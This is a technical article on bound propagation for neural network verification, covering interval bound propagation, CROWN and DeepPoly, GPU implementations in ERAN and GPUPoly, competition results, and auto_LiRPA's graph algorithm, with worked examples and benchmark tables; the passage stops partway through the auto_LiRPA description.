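# Software frameworks and GPU acceleration for neural network bound propagation

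## What a bound propagation program computes, and why it suits a GPU

Bound propagation is a family of algorithms that compute guaranteed limits on what a neural network can output. Given a network and a region of possible inputs, the program returns lower and upper bounds on each output that hold for every input in the region. Researchers use these bounds mostly for verification, which means proving that a network has some property on every input in the region. They also use them during training to produce networks whose properties are easier to prove. The formulas are short, but applying them to a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons takes a great deal of arithmetic, which the leading tools do on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips also used to train networks.

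### The task

A verification task consists of an input region, a network and a property of the outputs. The region is usually a box, in which each input coordinate varies between its own lower and upper limit. For an image classifier, the box might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel. The network alternates affine layers, which compute $z = Wx + b$ from a weight matrix $W$ and a bias vector $b$, with nonlinear functions that act on each neuron separately. The most common is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

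The property is typically a linear inequality. A classifier outputs one score per class, and its label stays the same throughout the box if the correct class's score minus each other class's score stays positive. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a tool that appends these differences to the network as one more affine layer. Finding a positive lower bound on each output of the extended network then proves the property. Bounding each difference directly gives a tighter bound than bounding the two scores separately and subtracting, because an input that lowers one score may also lower the other.

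Testing samples can disprove the property but cannot prove it, because any number of passing samples leaves the rest of the box unchecked. A box around an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2^784 corners alone. A directed search finds failures better than random sampling does, but still misses some. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a small convolutional network appears robust around an image of an eight. They ran projected gradient descent, an attack that follows the network's gradient towards a misclassification, for 200 steps with 10 random restarts, and the network still classified the worst image found as an eight. Exhaustive search then found an image within the same distance that the network classifies as a two.

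Given enough time, a complete verifier always correctly determines whether a property holds. An incomplete verifier computes a sound bound, so it never certifies a false property, but the bound may be too loose to show whether the property holds. Complete verification is slow because the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that Reluplex, an early complete verifier, can take several hours on a network with 300 neurons. Bound propagation alone is incomplete, but complete verifiers use it as the inner step of a search.

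### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest form, interval bound propagation (IBP), passes one lower and one upper number per neuron forward through the network. For an affine layer it is convenient to write the interval $[l, u]$ as a centre and a radius:

$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}(u + l), \qquad \rho = \tfrac{1}{2}(u - l), \qquad \mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad \rho' = |W|\,\rho.$$

For a linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$, interval bound propagation (IBP) takes input intervals with midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $\rho$ and computes $\mu' = W\mu + b$ and $\rho' = |W|\rho$, where $|W|$ is $W$ with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The new limits are $\mu' - \rho'$ and $\mu' + \rho'$. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP applies it to both ends of each interval.

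A network small enough to work by hand shows what this gives. Let the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie in $[-1, 1]$, and let

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2).$$

The inputs have centre 0 and radius 1, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ both have centre 0 and radius 2 and lie in $[-2, 2]$. After ReLU, each lies in $[0, 2]$. Adding these two intervals gives the IBP bound, $y \in [0, 4]$.

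The true range is $[0, 2]$. If both $z_1$ and $z_2$ are positive, $y$ equals $2x_1$, and if only one is positive, $y$ equals that one. Both cases give at most 2. IBP gives an upper bound of 4 because it adds the largest value of $z_1$, which requires $x_2 = 1$, to the largest value of $z_2$, which requires $x_2 = -1$. It stores only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, so it loses the fact that the neurons share an input. This also happens without any ReLU. The sum $z_1 + z_2$ equals $2x_1$ and lies in $[-2, 2]$, but IBP gives $[-4, 4]$. In a deep network this slack builds up from layer to layer.

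### Linear relaxation and the backward pass

CROWN, which Zhang and Weng's group published in 2018, keeps track of shared inputs by carrying linear functions instead of numbers. LeCates and Wu treat it as equivalent to DeepPoly, an analysis from the program verification literature. An affine layer is already linear, so it needs no approximation. A ReLU needs a linear relaxation, which is a pair of straight lines that bound the function from below and above on the interval $[l, u]$ containing the neuron's input.

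If $u \le 0$, ReLU is the constant 0 on that interval, and if $l \ge 0$, it is the identity. Both lines then coincide with the function. A neuron with $l < 0 < u$ is unstable, and its lines are

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line runs through the two endpoints of the graph. For the lower line, any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid. For smooth functions such as the sigmoid, tangents and chords serve as the bounding lines.

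The computation then starts at the output and works towards the input. It carries a coefficient matrix $A$, with one row per quantity to be bounded and one column per neuron of the current layer, together with a vector of constants $d$. At the start $A$ is the identity matrix, or the matrix of score differences that encodes the property. Suppose the program has already established that the outputs are at least $Ah + d$, where $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and $z = Wx + b$. It replaces $h$ by its lines, which gives

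$$A' = A_{+}\,S_{\text{low}} + A_{-}\,S_{\text{up}}, \qquad d' = d + A_{-}\,t_{\text{up}}.$$

Here $A_+$ keeps the positive entries of $A$ and sets the others to zero, $A_-$ keeps the negative ones, $S_{\text{low}}$ and $S_{\text{up}}$ are diagonal matrices of slopes, and $t_{\text{up}}$ holds the intercepts of the upper lines. The sign matters because a negative coefficient turns an upper limit on a neuron into a lower limit on the output. Going through the affine layer is exact:

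$$A'' = A'W, \qquad d'' = d' + A'b.$$

For an upper bound on the outputs, the two kinds of line change places. When the pass reaches the input, each quantity has a bound of the form $a^\top x + d$, and its minimum over the box has a closed form,

$$d + \sum_j \min(a_j l_j,\; a_j u_j),$$

since each coordinate can go to whichever end of its interval is worse.

In the small example, the upper line of both neurons is $\tfrac{1}{2}z + 1$, because $l = -2$ and $u = 2$. The pass starts with $A = [1, 1]$. After the ReLU step it has $A' = [\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}]$ and $d' = 2$, and multiplying by the weight matrix gives $[1, 0]$. So $y \le x_1 + 2$, and the upper bound is 3. The $x_2$ terms have cancelled, which IBP could not make them do. On a network made only of affine layers, all terms cancel correctly, and *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of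 propagation adds no error.

The lower bound depends on the slope $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$ for both neurons, the result is $y \ge 0$, which is exact. With $\alpha = 1$ for both, it is $y \ge z_1 + z_2 = 2x_1$, whose minimum is $-2$. This bound is sound but worse than the one from IBP, and a sum of two ReLUs can never be negative. It is the bound produced by the 2018 rule of Zhang and colleagues, which chooses slope 1 when $u \ge |l|$ and slope 0 otherwise, to minimise the area between the line and the function. Here $u = |l|$, so both slopes leave the same area and the choice depends on how the rule handles ties. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the library auto_LiRPA, gives the condition as $u > |l|$, so the slope is 0 and the lower bound is 0 instead of $-2$.

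The weakness also appears where there are no ties. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) traced CROWN's looser bounds, compared with IBP's on networks trained with IBP, to this adaptive choice of slope. Minimising the area at each neuron works well on normally trained networks, but it ignores how each slope affects the final bound. To guard against the problem, a program can also compute the IBP bound and keep the better of the two, or it can tune the slopes by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does.

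No choice of slope tightens the upper bound, because that bound depends only on the upper lines. The backward pass can prove $y \le 3.5$, but IBP cannot. Neither method can prove $y \le 2.5$, although it is also true.

### Where the cost lies

IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes, according to Gowal and colleagues. A backward bounding pass can be compared with backpropagation of gradients, which takes roughly as much computation as a forward pass. Backpropagation carries a single row of numbers from the output to the input because it differentiates a single quantity, whereas a backward bounding pass carries one row for each quantity to be bounded, so bounding ten outputs takes about as much computation as ten backpropagations.

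That alone would take little compute, but the ReLU lines also require $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron, and these intermediate bounds must be computed first. In the example, IBP computed them exactly because $z_1$ and $z_2$ are affine functions of the input. From the second hidden layer on, IBP's intervals are generally too wide, which loosens the final bound. If the example had used the interval $[-3, 3]$ for both $z_1$ and $z_2$, the upper lines would have been $\tfrac{1}{2}z + 1.5$ and the final bound 4, no better than IBP. Wider intervals also turn stable neurons into unstable ones.

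Each layer's lines depend on the bounds of the layers before it, so full CROWN works layer by layer, running a backward pass from every hidden neuron as if it were an output.

| Method | What the program carries | Approximate cost in ordinary passes |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | two numbers per neuron, forward | 2 |
| Backward pass with intermediate bounds from IBP | one row per output | one per output |
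| Full CROWN | one row per hidden neuron and per output | one per hidden neuron, plus one per output |

The largest network that Gowal's group trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, has about 230,000 hidden units. Bounding its ten outputs takes ten rows, while bounding its hidden units takes up to 230,000. The actual ratio of work is somewhat smaller, because passes from early layers are short and a program can skip neurons that IBP has already shown to be stable, but the intermediate bounds still account for nearly all of the computation.

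With $L$ layers of $n$ neurons, one ordinary pass takes about $Ln^2$ multiplications. Bounding about $Ln$ hidden neurons and $n_L$ outputs therefore takes on the order of $Ln^2(Ln + n_L)$ multiplications. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a hybrid, CROWN-IBP, that takes the intermediate bounds from IBP, which removes the $Ln$ term and leaves $Ln^2 n_L$. The resulting bounds are less tight, but this trade-off is often worthwhile in training, where the program must compute bounds at every step.

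### Matrix products against linear programs

A GPU contains thousands of small arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on different numbers. It reaches full speed on large, regular jobs, especially large matrix multiplications. It provides little speedup when each step depends on the previous result or requires different instructions.

The backward pass suits a GPU because the work within each layer can run in parallel, although the layers must be processed in order. Its main step is the product $A'W$, or the corresponding transposed convolution in a convolutional layer. If $A'$ has 5,000 rows, one product carries the bounds of 5,000 neurons back through a layer, and no row needs the result of any other. The ReLU step then chooses one of two slopes for each entry according to its sign, independently of the other entries. Different input boxes can also be processed together. *GEAR*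 (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores the coefficients for $K$ boxes, $m+1$ functions and $n$ variables in one array of size $K \times (m+1) \times n$, so a single GPU computation can handle many functions over many boxes. CROWN's first implementation already consisted mostly of matrix operations. Its developers limited it to one processor thread to keep their comparisons fair, and it still handled a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute.

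The main alternative when CROWN appeared was linear programming (LP), the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints. An LP verifier gives each unstable ReLU its own variable $h$ and imposes $h \ge 0$, $h \ge z$ and the upper line together, whereas CROWN must choose one lower line in advance. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes CROWN and DeepPoly as greedy solutions of this kind of relaxed problem. An LP is therefore at least as tight when it uses the same intermediate bounds. In the small example, the LP and the backward pass with slope 0 both give $[0, 3]$, so even the exact LP solution leaves the upper bound above the true maximum of 2.

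A verifier must solve separate problems for each neuron to get the best intermediate bounds from LPs, and Salman and colleagues observe that practical networks can require millions. They solved these LPs for a range of networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which took more than 22 CPU-years. The certified radius, the distance within which the verifier can guarantee the label, was only slightly larger than with an existing fast method. The distance at which an attack succeeded was still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radius. The extra tightness of an LP therefore helped little when computing a single bound on a whole region. It can help more inside a search, where a tighter bound may save further splitting.

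Classical LP solvers also fit GPUs badly. The simplex method moves from one corner of the feasible set to the next, and each move depends on the last. Interior-point methods solve a new sparse system of equations at every iteration. *Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) gives sparse linear algebra as the reason precise LP solvers usually run on CPUs. A verifier can distribute one layer's LPs across many processor cores, but each LP remains a separate job with its own number of iterations. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) cite the amount of computation LPs require and the difficulty of parallelising them as reasons to replace them with bound propagation.

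This applies to particular solvers, and is less true than it was. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes PDLP, a solver built on simple gradient-like steps, whose GPU versions show promising results against the classical methods. *B$^3$-PWL* (2026) solves batches of LPs on a GPU as the core of an exact search for piecewise-linear optimisation problems, though not for neural networks.

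Bound propagation computes a closed-form bound for each box, without an iterative solver. Zhou and colleagues apply it outside neural networks, in a solver for general nonlinear optimisation. They accept a looser bound per box than a full LP relaxation would give and make up for it by bounding many more boxes per GPU step. With a limit of 180 seconds per problem, their solver finished 421 of 505 benchmark problems. The commercial solver Gurobi finished 401, including 18 that theirs did not. The advantage appears on strongly nonlinear problems of low and moderate dimension but does not extend to large structured models.

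## ERAN and GPUPoly: from CPU libraries to GPU code

DeepPoly first ran on CPUs as part of *ERAN* (ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks), a larger tool from a group at ETH Zurich that also built tools for analysing conventional programs. ERAN was written in Python and used *ELINA*, a separate ETH Zurich library, for most of the numerical work. ELINA implements numerical abstract domains, which are families of shapes (such as octagons, polyhedra and zonotopes) that an analyser uses to enclose every value a program's variables can take. The first packaged release, which OCaml's *package elina* (2018) dates to April 2018, was for conventional programs only, and the group later added domains for neural networks. ELINA was fast because it used CPU techniques such as vector instructions that process several numbers at once and memory layouts that keep related data close together.

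### What ERAN computed

A user gave ERAN a network file, the name of a dataset, a radius ε and a choice of analysis. For image classifiers, the user could also supply the mean and standard deviation used to normalise the pixels. For ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, ERAN had ten built-in properties, and the user picked one by number. ERAN also accepted input regions other than boxes, including zonotopes and geometric transformations of an image. It first checked whether the network classified each unmodified image correctly. It then printed "Verified safe", "Verified unsafe" with a counterexample, or "Failed" if it found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

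The cheapest analysis, DeepZ, pushes a zonotope forward through the network. A zonotope is a centre plus a weighted sum of direction vectors, with each weight free to vary between −1 and 1. Affine layers map a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. At an unstable ReLU, DeepZ encloses the function between two parallel lines of slope $u/(u-l)$ and adds one new direction to cover the gap between them. In the example network from the previous section, both hidden neurons have inputs in $[-2, 2]$, so DeepZ replaces each ReLU by

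$$h_i = \tfrac{1}{2}z_i + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}e_i, \qquad e_i \in [-1, 1].$$

The sum is $y = x_1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_2$, which lies in $[-1, 3]$. The upper bound matches DeepPoly's because the $x_2$ terms cancel here too. The lower bound is looser than DeepPoly's 0 because the lower line has to be parallel to the upper one.

DeepPoly can choose the lower line separately, but it needs a backward pass for every hidden neuron. ETH Zurich compared the two analyses on convolutional networks that had undergone DiffAI training, a form of certified training, using a 14-core server with 512 GB of memory:

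| Network | Neurons | ε | DeepZ verified | DeepZ time per image | DeepPoly verified | DeepPoly time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvBig | 48,064 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s | 97% | 50 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 48,064 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s | 78% | 61 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 48,064 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s | 43% | 88 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 46 s | 40% | 331 s |

DeepPoly took five to ten times as long and verified more images only in the harder cases. At ε = 0.2 it verified slightly fewer, so neither analysis is always tighter.

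Two further analyses, RefineZono and RefinePoly, tightened these bounds with Gurobi, a commercial solver. For selected neurons, they solved either a linear program or a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which some variables must be whole numbers. A MILP can represent an unstable ReLU exactly, with a variable that is 0 on the flat side and 1 on the sloped side, but the solver may have to try many combinations of these values. ERAN therefore limited each solver call to one second by default, so the same command could give different results on a faster machine.

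The final version of RefinePoly also used PRIMA, which derives joint constraints on small groups of neurons. On a fully connected MNIST network with 510 neurons, it took 159 seconds per image and verified 510 of 960 correctly classified images at ε = 0.026. Attacks had failed on 842 of the 960, so 332 images remained undecided even on this small network. For small enough networks, ERAN could also act as a complete verifier by encoding the entire problem as a MILP. On ACAS Xu, this took between 1.1 and 111 seconds on average, depending on the property.

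### Why each layer needed its own code

ERAN read a network file one operation at a time and translated each operation into a layer that its analyses supported. These included fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling as the nonlinear functions. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, counted 22 ONNX operations that ERAN could read. Their counts for three other verifiers ranged from 12 to 15, but ERAN's 22 were still a small part of the operations a network designer could use.

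Each nonlinear function needs its own rule for turning an input interval into bounding lines, and a proof that the lines are valid for every interval. Max-pooling, for example, outputs the largest of several inputs. If one input's lower bound exceeds every other input's upper bound, the output equals that input. Otherwise, the input with the largest lower bound is a valid lower line, and the largest upper bound is a valid constant upper line. Programmers must implement each rule separately for zonotopes and for pairs of lines, because the calculations differ, and again for the GPU. Coverage was therefore uneven. ETH Zurich published a DeepZ result but no DeepPoly result for Skip, a residual MNIST network.

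Shriver and colleagues built a tool that rewrites some unsupported operations as supported ones before passing the network to a verifier. For example, batch normalisation rescales and shifts each channel, so the tool removes it by multiplying the preceding convolution's weights by the scale and adjusting its bias. Rewriting networks and properties in such ways raised the share of existing benchmarks that verifiers could run from 30% to 74%. Rewriting does not help with a function that no combination of supported layers can reproduce. The auto_LiRPA library later automated much of the remaining work by composing bounds for whole networks from rules for basic operations.

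### GPUPoly's backward pass

Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) moved DeepPoly to the GPU in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*. Their program, GPUPoly, became another analysis within ERAN. It keeps DeepPoly's relaxation, so any gain comes from how it organises the computation.

GPUPoly computes the bounds of a whole layer together, as a series of matrix products with one row per neuron. After each step, it substitutes the known intervals of the current layer's neurons into the expression to get a candidate bound. It keeps the tightest candidate. In the small example, the candidates for the upper bound of $y$ are, in order, 4 at the ReLU outputs, 4 at the ReLU inputs and 3 at the network's inputs.

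GPUPoly avoids much of the computation in these products for convolutional layers, where each neuron depends on only a small window of the previous layer. The older CPU code exploited this by storing each nonzero coefficient with the index of its neuron. Such lists save memory, but their irregular layout is poorly suited to a GPU.

GPUPoly instead works out in advance which block of neurons each row can reach. Müller and colleagues call this block the dependence set. For square filters of width $f$ that move in steps of $s$ neurons, its width grows by the rule

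$$w_{\text{next}} = (w - 1)\,s + f,$$

starting from $w = 1$ for the neuron itself. In their illustration, a 3 × 3 filter followed by a 2 × 2 filter, both with step 1, gives widths of 3 and 4. With two channels, the row needs 18 coefficients instead of 50 in the first layer it reaches, and 32 instead of 72 in the next. Because every block is a regular cuboid, the program can store its coefficients as a small dense array and know where each one belongs without storing an index.

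Each step back through a convolution is then a separate transposed convolution for each row, which maps one block to the next larger one. GPUPoly processes the rows in parallel, and within each row it also processes the channels of the earlier layer in parallel. Those channels are adjacent in memory, so the GPU can read them efficiently. The saving shrinks as the pass moves further back, because the blocks grow and may eventually cover the whole layer. Fully connected layers have no such structure to exploit.

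GPUPoly also saves work on stable neurons, whose relaxation is already exact and doesn't need tighter bounds. It first runs IBP, then starts backward passes only for the neurons that IBP doesn't prove stable. During a pass, it regularly checks the candidate bounds and removes a neuron's row once they show that the neuron is stable. After finishing a layer, it runs IBP forward again from the improved bounds, which may reveal more stable neurons in later layers.

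Removing rows is awkward on a GPU because thousands of threads have to coordinate where the surviving rows go. GPUPoly assigns one thread to each row, which marks the row 1 if it stays and 0 if it goes. A parallel running sum then adds up the marks before each surviving row to give its new position. If the marks are 1, 0, 1, 1, the three surviving rows move to positions 0, 1 and 2. The program also keeps a list of their original positions so it can assign the finished bounds to the right neurons. If IBP and the early candidates prove no neuron stable, the program does all the backward passes in full, and the checks add little work.

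Residual networks need an extra step because each residual block splits the signal into two branches and adds their outputs at the end. The backward pass goes through each branch separately, which gives two coefficient matrices at the block's input. These can differ in size, so the program aligns them before adding them entry by entry. Adding coefficients instead of finished bounds preserves cancellation. For example, if one branch contributes $+0.5x$ and the other $-0.5x$, the sum is exactly zero.

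Memory remains a limit even with these savings. For two layers of 50,000 neurons each, a dense coefficient matrix would have 2.5 billion entries and take 10 GB in 32-bit numbers, or 20 GB if each entry were an interval. Müller's group used a GPU with 16 GB of memory. When the rows do not all fit, GPUPoly processes them in chunks. According to Müller and colleagues, the PyTorch implementations of full CROWN ran out of memory at around 170,000 neurons. PyTorch tools later added their own compact storage for convolutions.

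### Keeping the bounds valid under rounding

Computers round after almost every arithmetic operation on real numbers, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. A verifier that ignores rounding can compute a bound that is slightly too tight and so declare a false property proven. Rounding also affects the network's own output, which can vary between machines because different hardware may add the terms in different orders.

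GPUPoly stores each coefficient as an interval and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. It also widens the terms of every sum to the next representable number, so that the bounds cover rounding errors in the network's own execution. Standard GPU matrix libraries do not support this arithmetic, so Müller and colleagues wrote their own multiply-and-add operation and used Cutlass, a code library for GPU matrix products, to divide the work into tiles.

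They estimate that this takes twice the memory and more than twice as many operations. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) give a higher estimate in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* for the version of ERAN that entered the contest. It performed four times as many operations as ordinary arithmetic and used 64-bit numbers, which some GPUs with few 64-bit units process up to 16 times more slowly than 32-bit ones. On those GPUs, it could be up to 64 times slower than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The V100, which both Müller's group and the competition used, runs 64-bit arithmetic at about half its 32-bit speed, so the slowdown there would be about 8 times.

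The guarantee covered only ERAN's own arithmetic. When an analysis called Gurobi, the solver's rounding errors were outside it.

### The experiments

Müller and colleagues tested 16 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with between 3,010 and 967,000 neurons. They ran GPUPoly on one Nvidia V100 GPU and compared it with the CPU version of DeepPoly on a 14-core processor and with CROWN-IBP, a hybrid method that needs less computation.

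GPUPoly and DeepPoly have the same precision, so comparing them best isolates the effect of the implementation. On a normally trained MNIST network with 88,000 neurons, the median time per image fell from 271 seconds to 266 milliseconds, a speedup of about 1,000 times. On a DiffAI-trained CIFAR-10 network with 230,000 neurons, it fell from 309 seconds to 4.54 milliseconds, a speedup of about 68,000 times. The paper reports a speedup of up to 250 times on normally trained networks, but the medians in its table imply factors between roughly 900 and 1,900.

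The GPU accounts for only part of these speedups. The CPU version completed the backward pass for every neuron, while GPUPoly could skip most of that work on the DiffAI networks because certified training leaves few unstable neurons. The much larger speedup on those networks suggests that skipping rows, which a CPU program could also have done, gained at least another factor of ten.

CROWN-IBP was much faster on medium-sized networks, but its bounds were often too loose to be useful. It verified no images on the three normally trained networks, while GPUPoly verified 20,695 of 25,352. On a network trained with CROWN-IBP, the two verified almost the same number of images, 9,332 and 9,338. The tighter analysis therefore mattered most for networks that had not been trained for verification.

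For the large residual networks, Müller's group used the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and tried to verify those that each network classified correctly:

| Network | Neurons | Training | ε | Correctly classified | CROWN-IBP verified | GPUPoly verified | GPUPoly median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | on attacks | 1/500 | 768 | 0 | 651 | 11.7 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | on attacks | 1/500 | 823 | 0 | 648 | 397 s |
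| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 371 | 203 | 244 | 4.03 ms |
| SkipNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 321 | 114 | 260 | 16.5 ms |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 138 | 268 | 16.9 ms |
| ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 126 | 229 | 34.5 ms |

The paper's headline result was a median verification time of 34.5 milliseconds per image for ResNet34, a network of almost a million neurons. This speed depended heavily on how the network was trained. The two versions of ResNet18 have the same number of neurons, yet the one trained on attacks took over 20,000 times as long to verify, even though its input region was much smaller. DiffAI training also greatly reduced accuracy. ResNet34 classified only 356 of the 1,000 images correctly, and GPUPoly verified 229 of those, or 23% of the full sample.

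The median also does not reflect the slow cases. On networks with certified training, most images finished almost at once, but a minority took orders of magnitude longer because few rows could be dropped early. CROWN-IBP's times on the residual networks, up to a minute per image, are a poor basis for comparison. The existing code did not support residual layers, so Müller's group wrote its own version, which lacked batching and other optimisations.

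### What became of ERAN

ERAN entered the first two editions of VNN-COMP, the yearly verification competition. The 2020 edition had no winner. In 2021, ERAN shared third place with OVAL, a verifier from Oxford. Their order depended on how the organisers subtracted startup time, because ERAN started more slowly when it used the GPU. ERAN scored 581.1 to OVAL's 582.0 when the organisers subtracted one startup time from all of ERAN's runs, and 643.4 to 581.8 when they used separate times for its CPU and GPU runs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, scored almost 780 out of 800.

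Bak and colleagues also report that ERAN computed its relaxations on the GPU but solved its linear and integer programs on the CPU, so it needed both a strong GPU and a strong CPU. The competition's GPU machine had a weak CPU, which slowed ERAN down. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, list 8 virtual processor cores for that machine, compared with 48 for the CPU machine offered at the same cost.

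In 2022 the ETH group entered MN-BaB instead of ERAN, and it came second of eleven, behind α,β-CROWN. MN-BaB, introduced in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022), is built around PRIMA's joint constraints but replaces the calls to Gurobi with GPU calculations.

In the running example, the hidden inputs $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ satisfy $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 2$, so the ReLU outputs satisfy the joint constraint $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$. Any relaxation that treats the neurons one at a time misses this constraint, which is why both the backward pass and the linear program gave an upper bound of 3.

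MN-BaB includes such constraints in the backward pass through Lagrange multipliers, which are non-negative weights on the constraints. For any $\gamma \ge 0$,

$$h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; h_1 + h_2 + \gamma\,(2 - h_1 - h_2),$$

because the added term is never negative. With $\gamma = 1$ the right-hand side is exactly 2, the true maximum. Every non-negative $\gamma$ gives a valid bound, so the program can improve the weights by gradient steps and stop at any time. When the bound is still too loose, MN-BaB fixes the sign of an unstable neuron each way and bounds the two subproblems separately.

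Ferrari and colleagues compared MN-BaB with ERAN and with β-CROWN, which is part of the α,β-CROWN work. On ResNet8-A, the hardest of their residual networks for CIFAR-10, MN-BaB verified 23 of 100 images, β-CROWN 18 and ERAN 11. The increase from 18 to 23 matches the paper's claim of gains of up to 28%, but it is a difference of only five images. ERAN did better on the small networks. On the smallest convolutional MNIST network, it verified 73.2% of images, which was every image the attacks had not broken, while MN-BaB verified 71.0%.

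A further test on another residual network, ResNet6-A, measured how much each part of the new method contributed. With a standard rule for choosing which neuron to split, MN-BaB verified 42 of 100 images without joint constraints and 47 with them. New splitting rules raised this to 55. All versions ran in the same GPU framework, so the improvement came from the new methods rather than faster hardware.

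MN-BaB moved the computation into PyTorch, which made GPUs easier to use but gave up the special matrix code behind GPUPoly's rounding guarantee. Brix and colleagues noted that few or none of the tools submitted to the first three competitions were sound under floating-point arithmetic. They also traced the additional constraints used by the top two tools of 2022 to ERAN's 2021 entry, so ERAN's ideas stayed in use after it left the competition.

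Development of the software appears to have stopped. OCaml's *package elina* (2021) dates version 1.3.2 of ELINA to September 2021, and this was still the packaged version in May 2026. A package registry can lag behind the source code, but in April 2024 ERAN's own pages still gave installation instructions for a 2021 release of Gurobi and listed no publication newer than the PRIMA paper of January 2022. Work on joint constraints has continued elsewhere, for example in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026).

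## auto_LiRPA: deriving bounds automatically for any computational graph

Until 2020, groups that wanted CROWN-style bounds for a new type of network usually worked out the formulas by hand and wrote a program for that type alone, much as ETH Zurich's programmers had to write new code for each kind of layer. Xu and colleagues list such programs for residual networks, graph networks, recurrent networks and Transformers, the architecture behind large language models. They compare this to the time before automatic differentiation, when researchers had to program the gradients of each network themselves. None of the seven earlier programs they compared, including ERAN and the original CROWN code, could compute bounds from a user's existing model code without manual conversion.

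Xu's group first released auto_LiRPA, a PyTorch library, in February 2020. LiRPA stands for "linear relaxation based perturbation analysis", the group's collective term for CROWN, DeepPoly and related methods. A user defines a network in PyTorch as usual, and the library derives the bounds. Earlier papers had given rules for most single operations, such as ReLU or matrix multiplication. The group contributed an algorithm that combines these rules for any arrangement of operations.

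### One rule for each operation

PyTorch can represent a network as a computational graph. Each node is an operation, and each edge carries the result of one operation into another. The graph has no loops and starts from input nodes, which hold the data and the network's weights.

Automatic differentiation works on such a graph because each operation needs only its own derivative rule, and the chain rule combines these rules. auto_LiRPA gives each operation a bounding rule instead. In the backward pass, the rule takes the coefficient matrix $A$ for the operation's output and returns a coefficient matrix for each of its inputs and a constant. Affine operations and nonlinear functions of one variable, such as ReLU or tanh, use CROWN's rules from the first section. A nonlinear function of two variables, such as multiplication or division, uses a lower and an upper plane of the form $\alpha x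 + \beta y + \gamma$ instead of two lines.

For multiplication, the planes follow from a short argument. If $x$ lies in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$, then $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$ and $(x - l_x)(u_y - y)$ can't be negative. Multiplying these out gives

$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y.$$

Each entry in the product of two varying matrices is a sum of such products, so the same planes can bound it. Transformers need these bounds because their attention layers multiply computed values by each other, rather than by fixed weights as ordinary layers do.

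### The graph algorithm

The backward pass keeps one inequality true throughout. If $h_i$ is the value of node $i$, the upper bound on the output $h_o$ always has the form

$$h_o \;\le\; \sum_i A_i h_i + d.$$

The lower bound has the same form with its own coefficients and constant. The algorithm has five steps:

1. The library runs the model on a sample input and records the operations as a graph.
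2. It walks back from the output and counts, for every node, how many later nodes use its value. It counts only nodes that the chosen output depends on.
3. It sets the output's coefficient matrix to the identity, all other coefficients to zero and $d$ to zero. The inequality then just states that $h_o \le h_o$. The output goes into a queue.
4. It takes a node from the queue and applies its rule. It adds the new coefficients to any that the node's inputs already have, adds the constant to $d$, and clears the node's own coefficients. It then lowers the count of each input by one.
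5. When the count of an operation reaches zero, the operation joins the queue. The graph's input nodes never join it, so the pass stops there.

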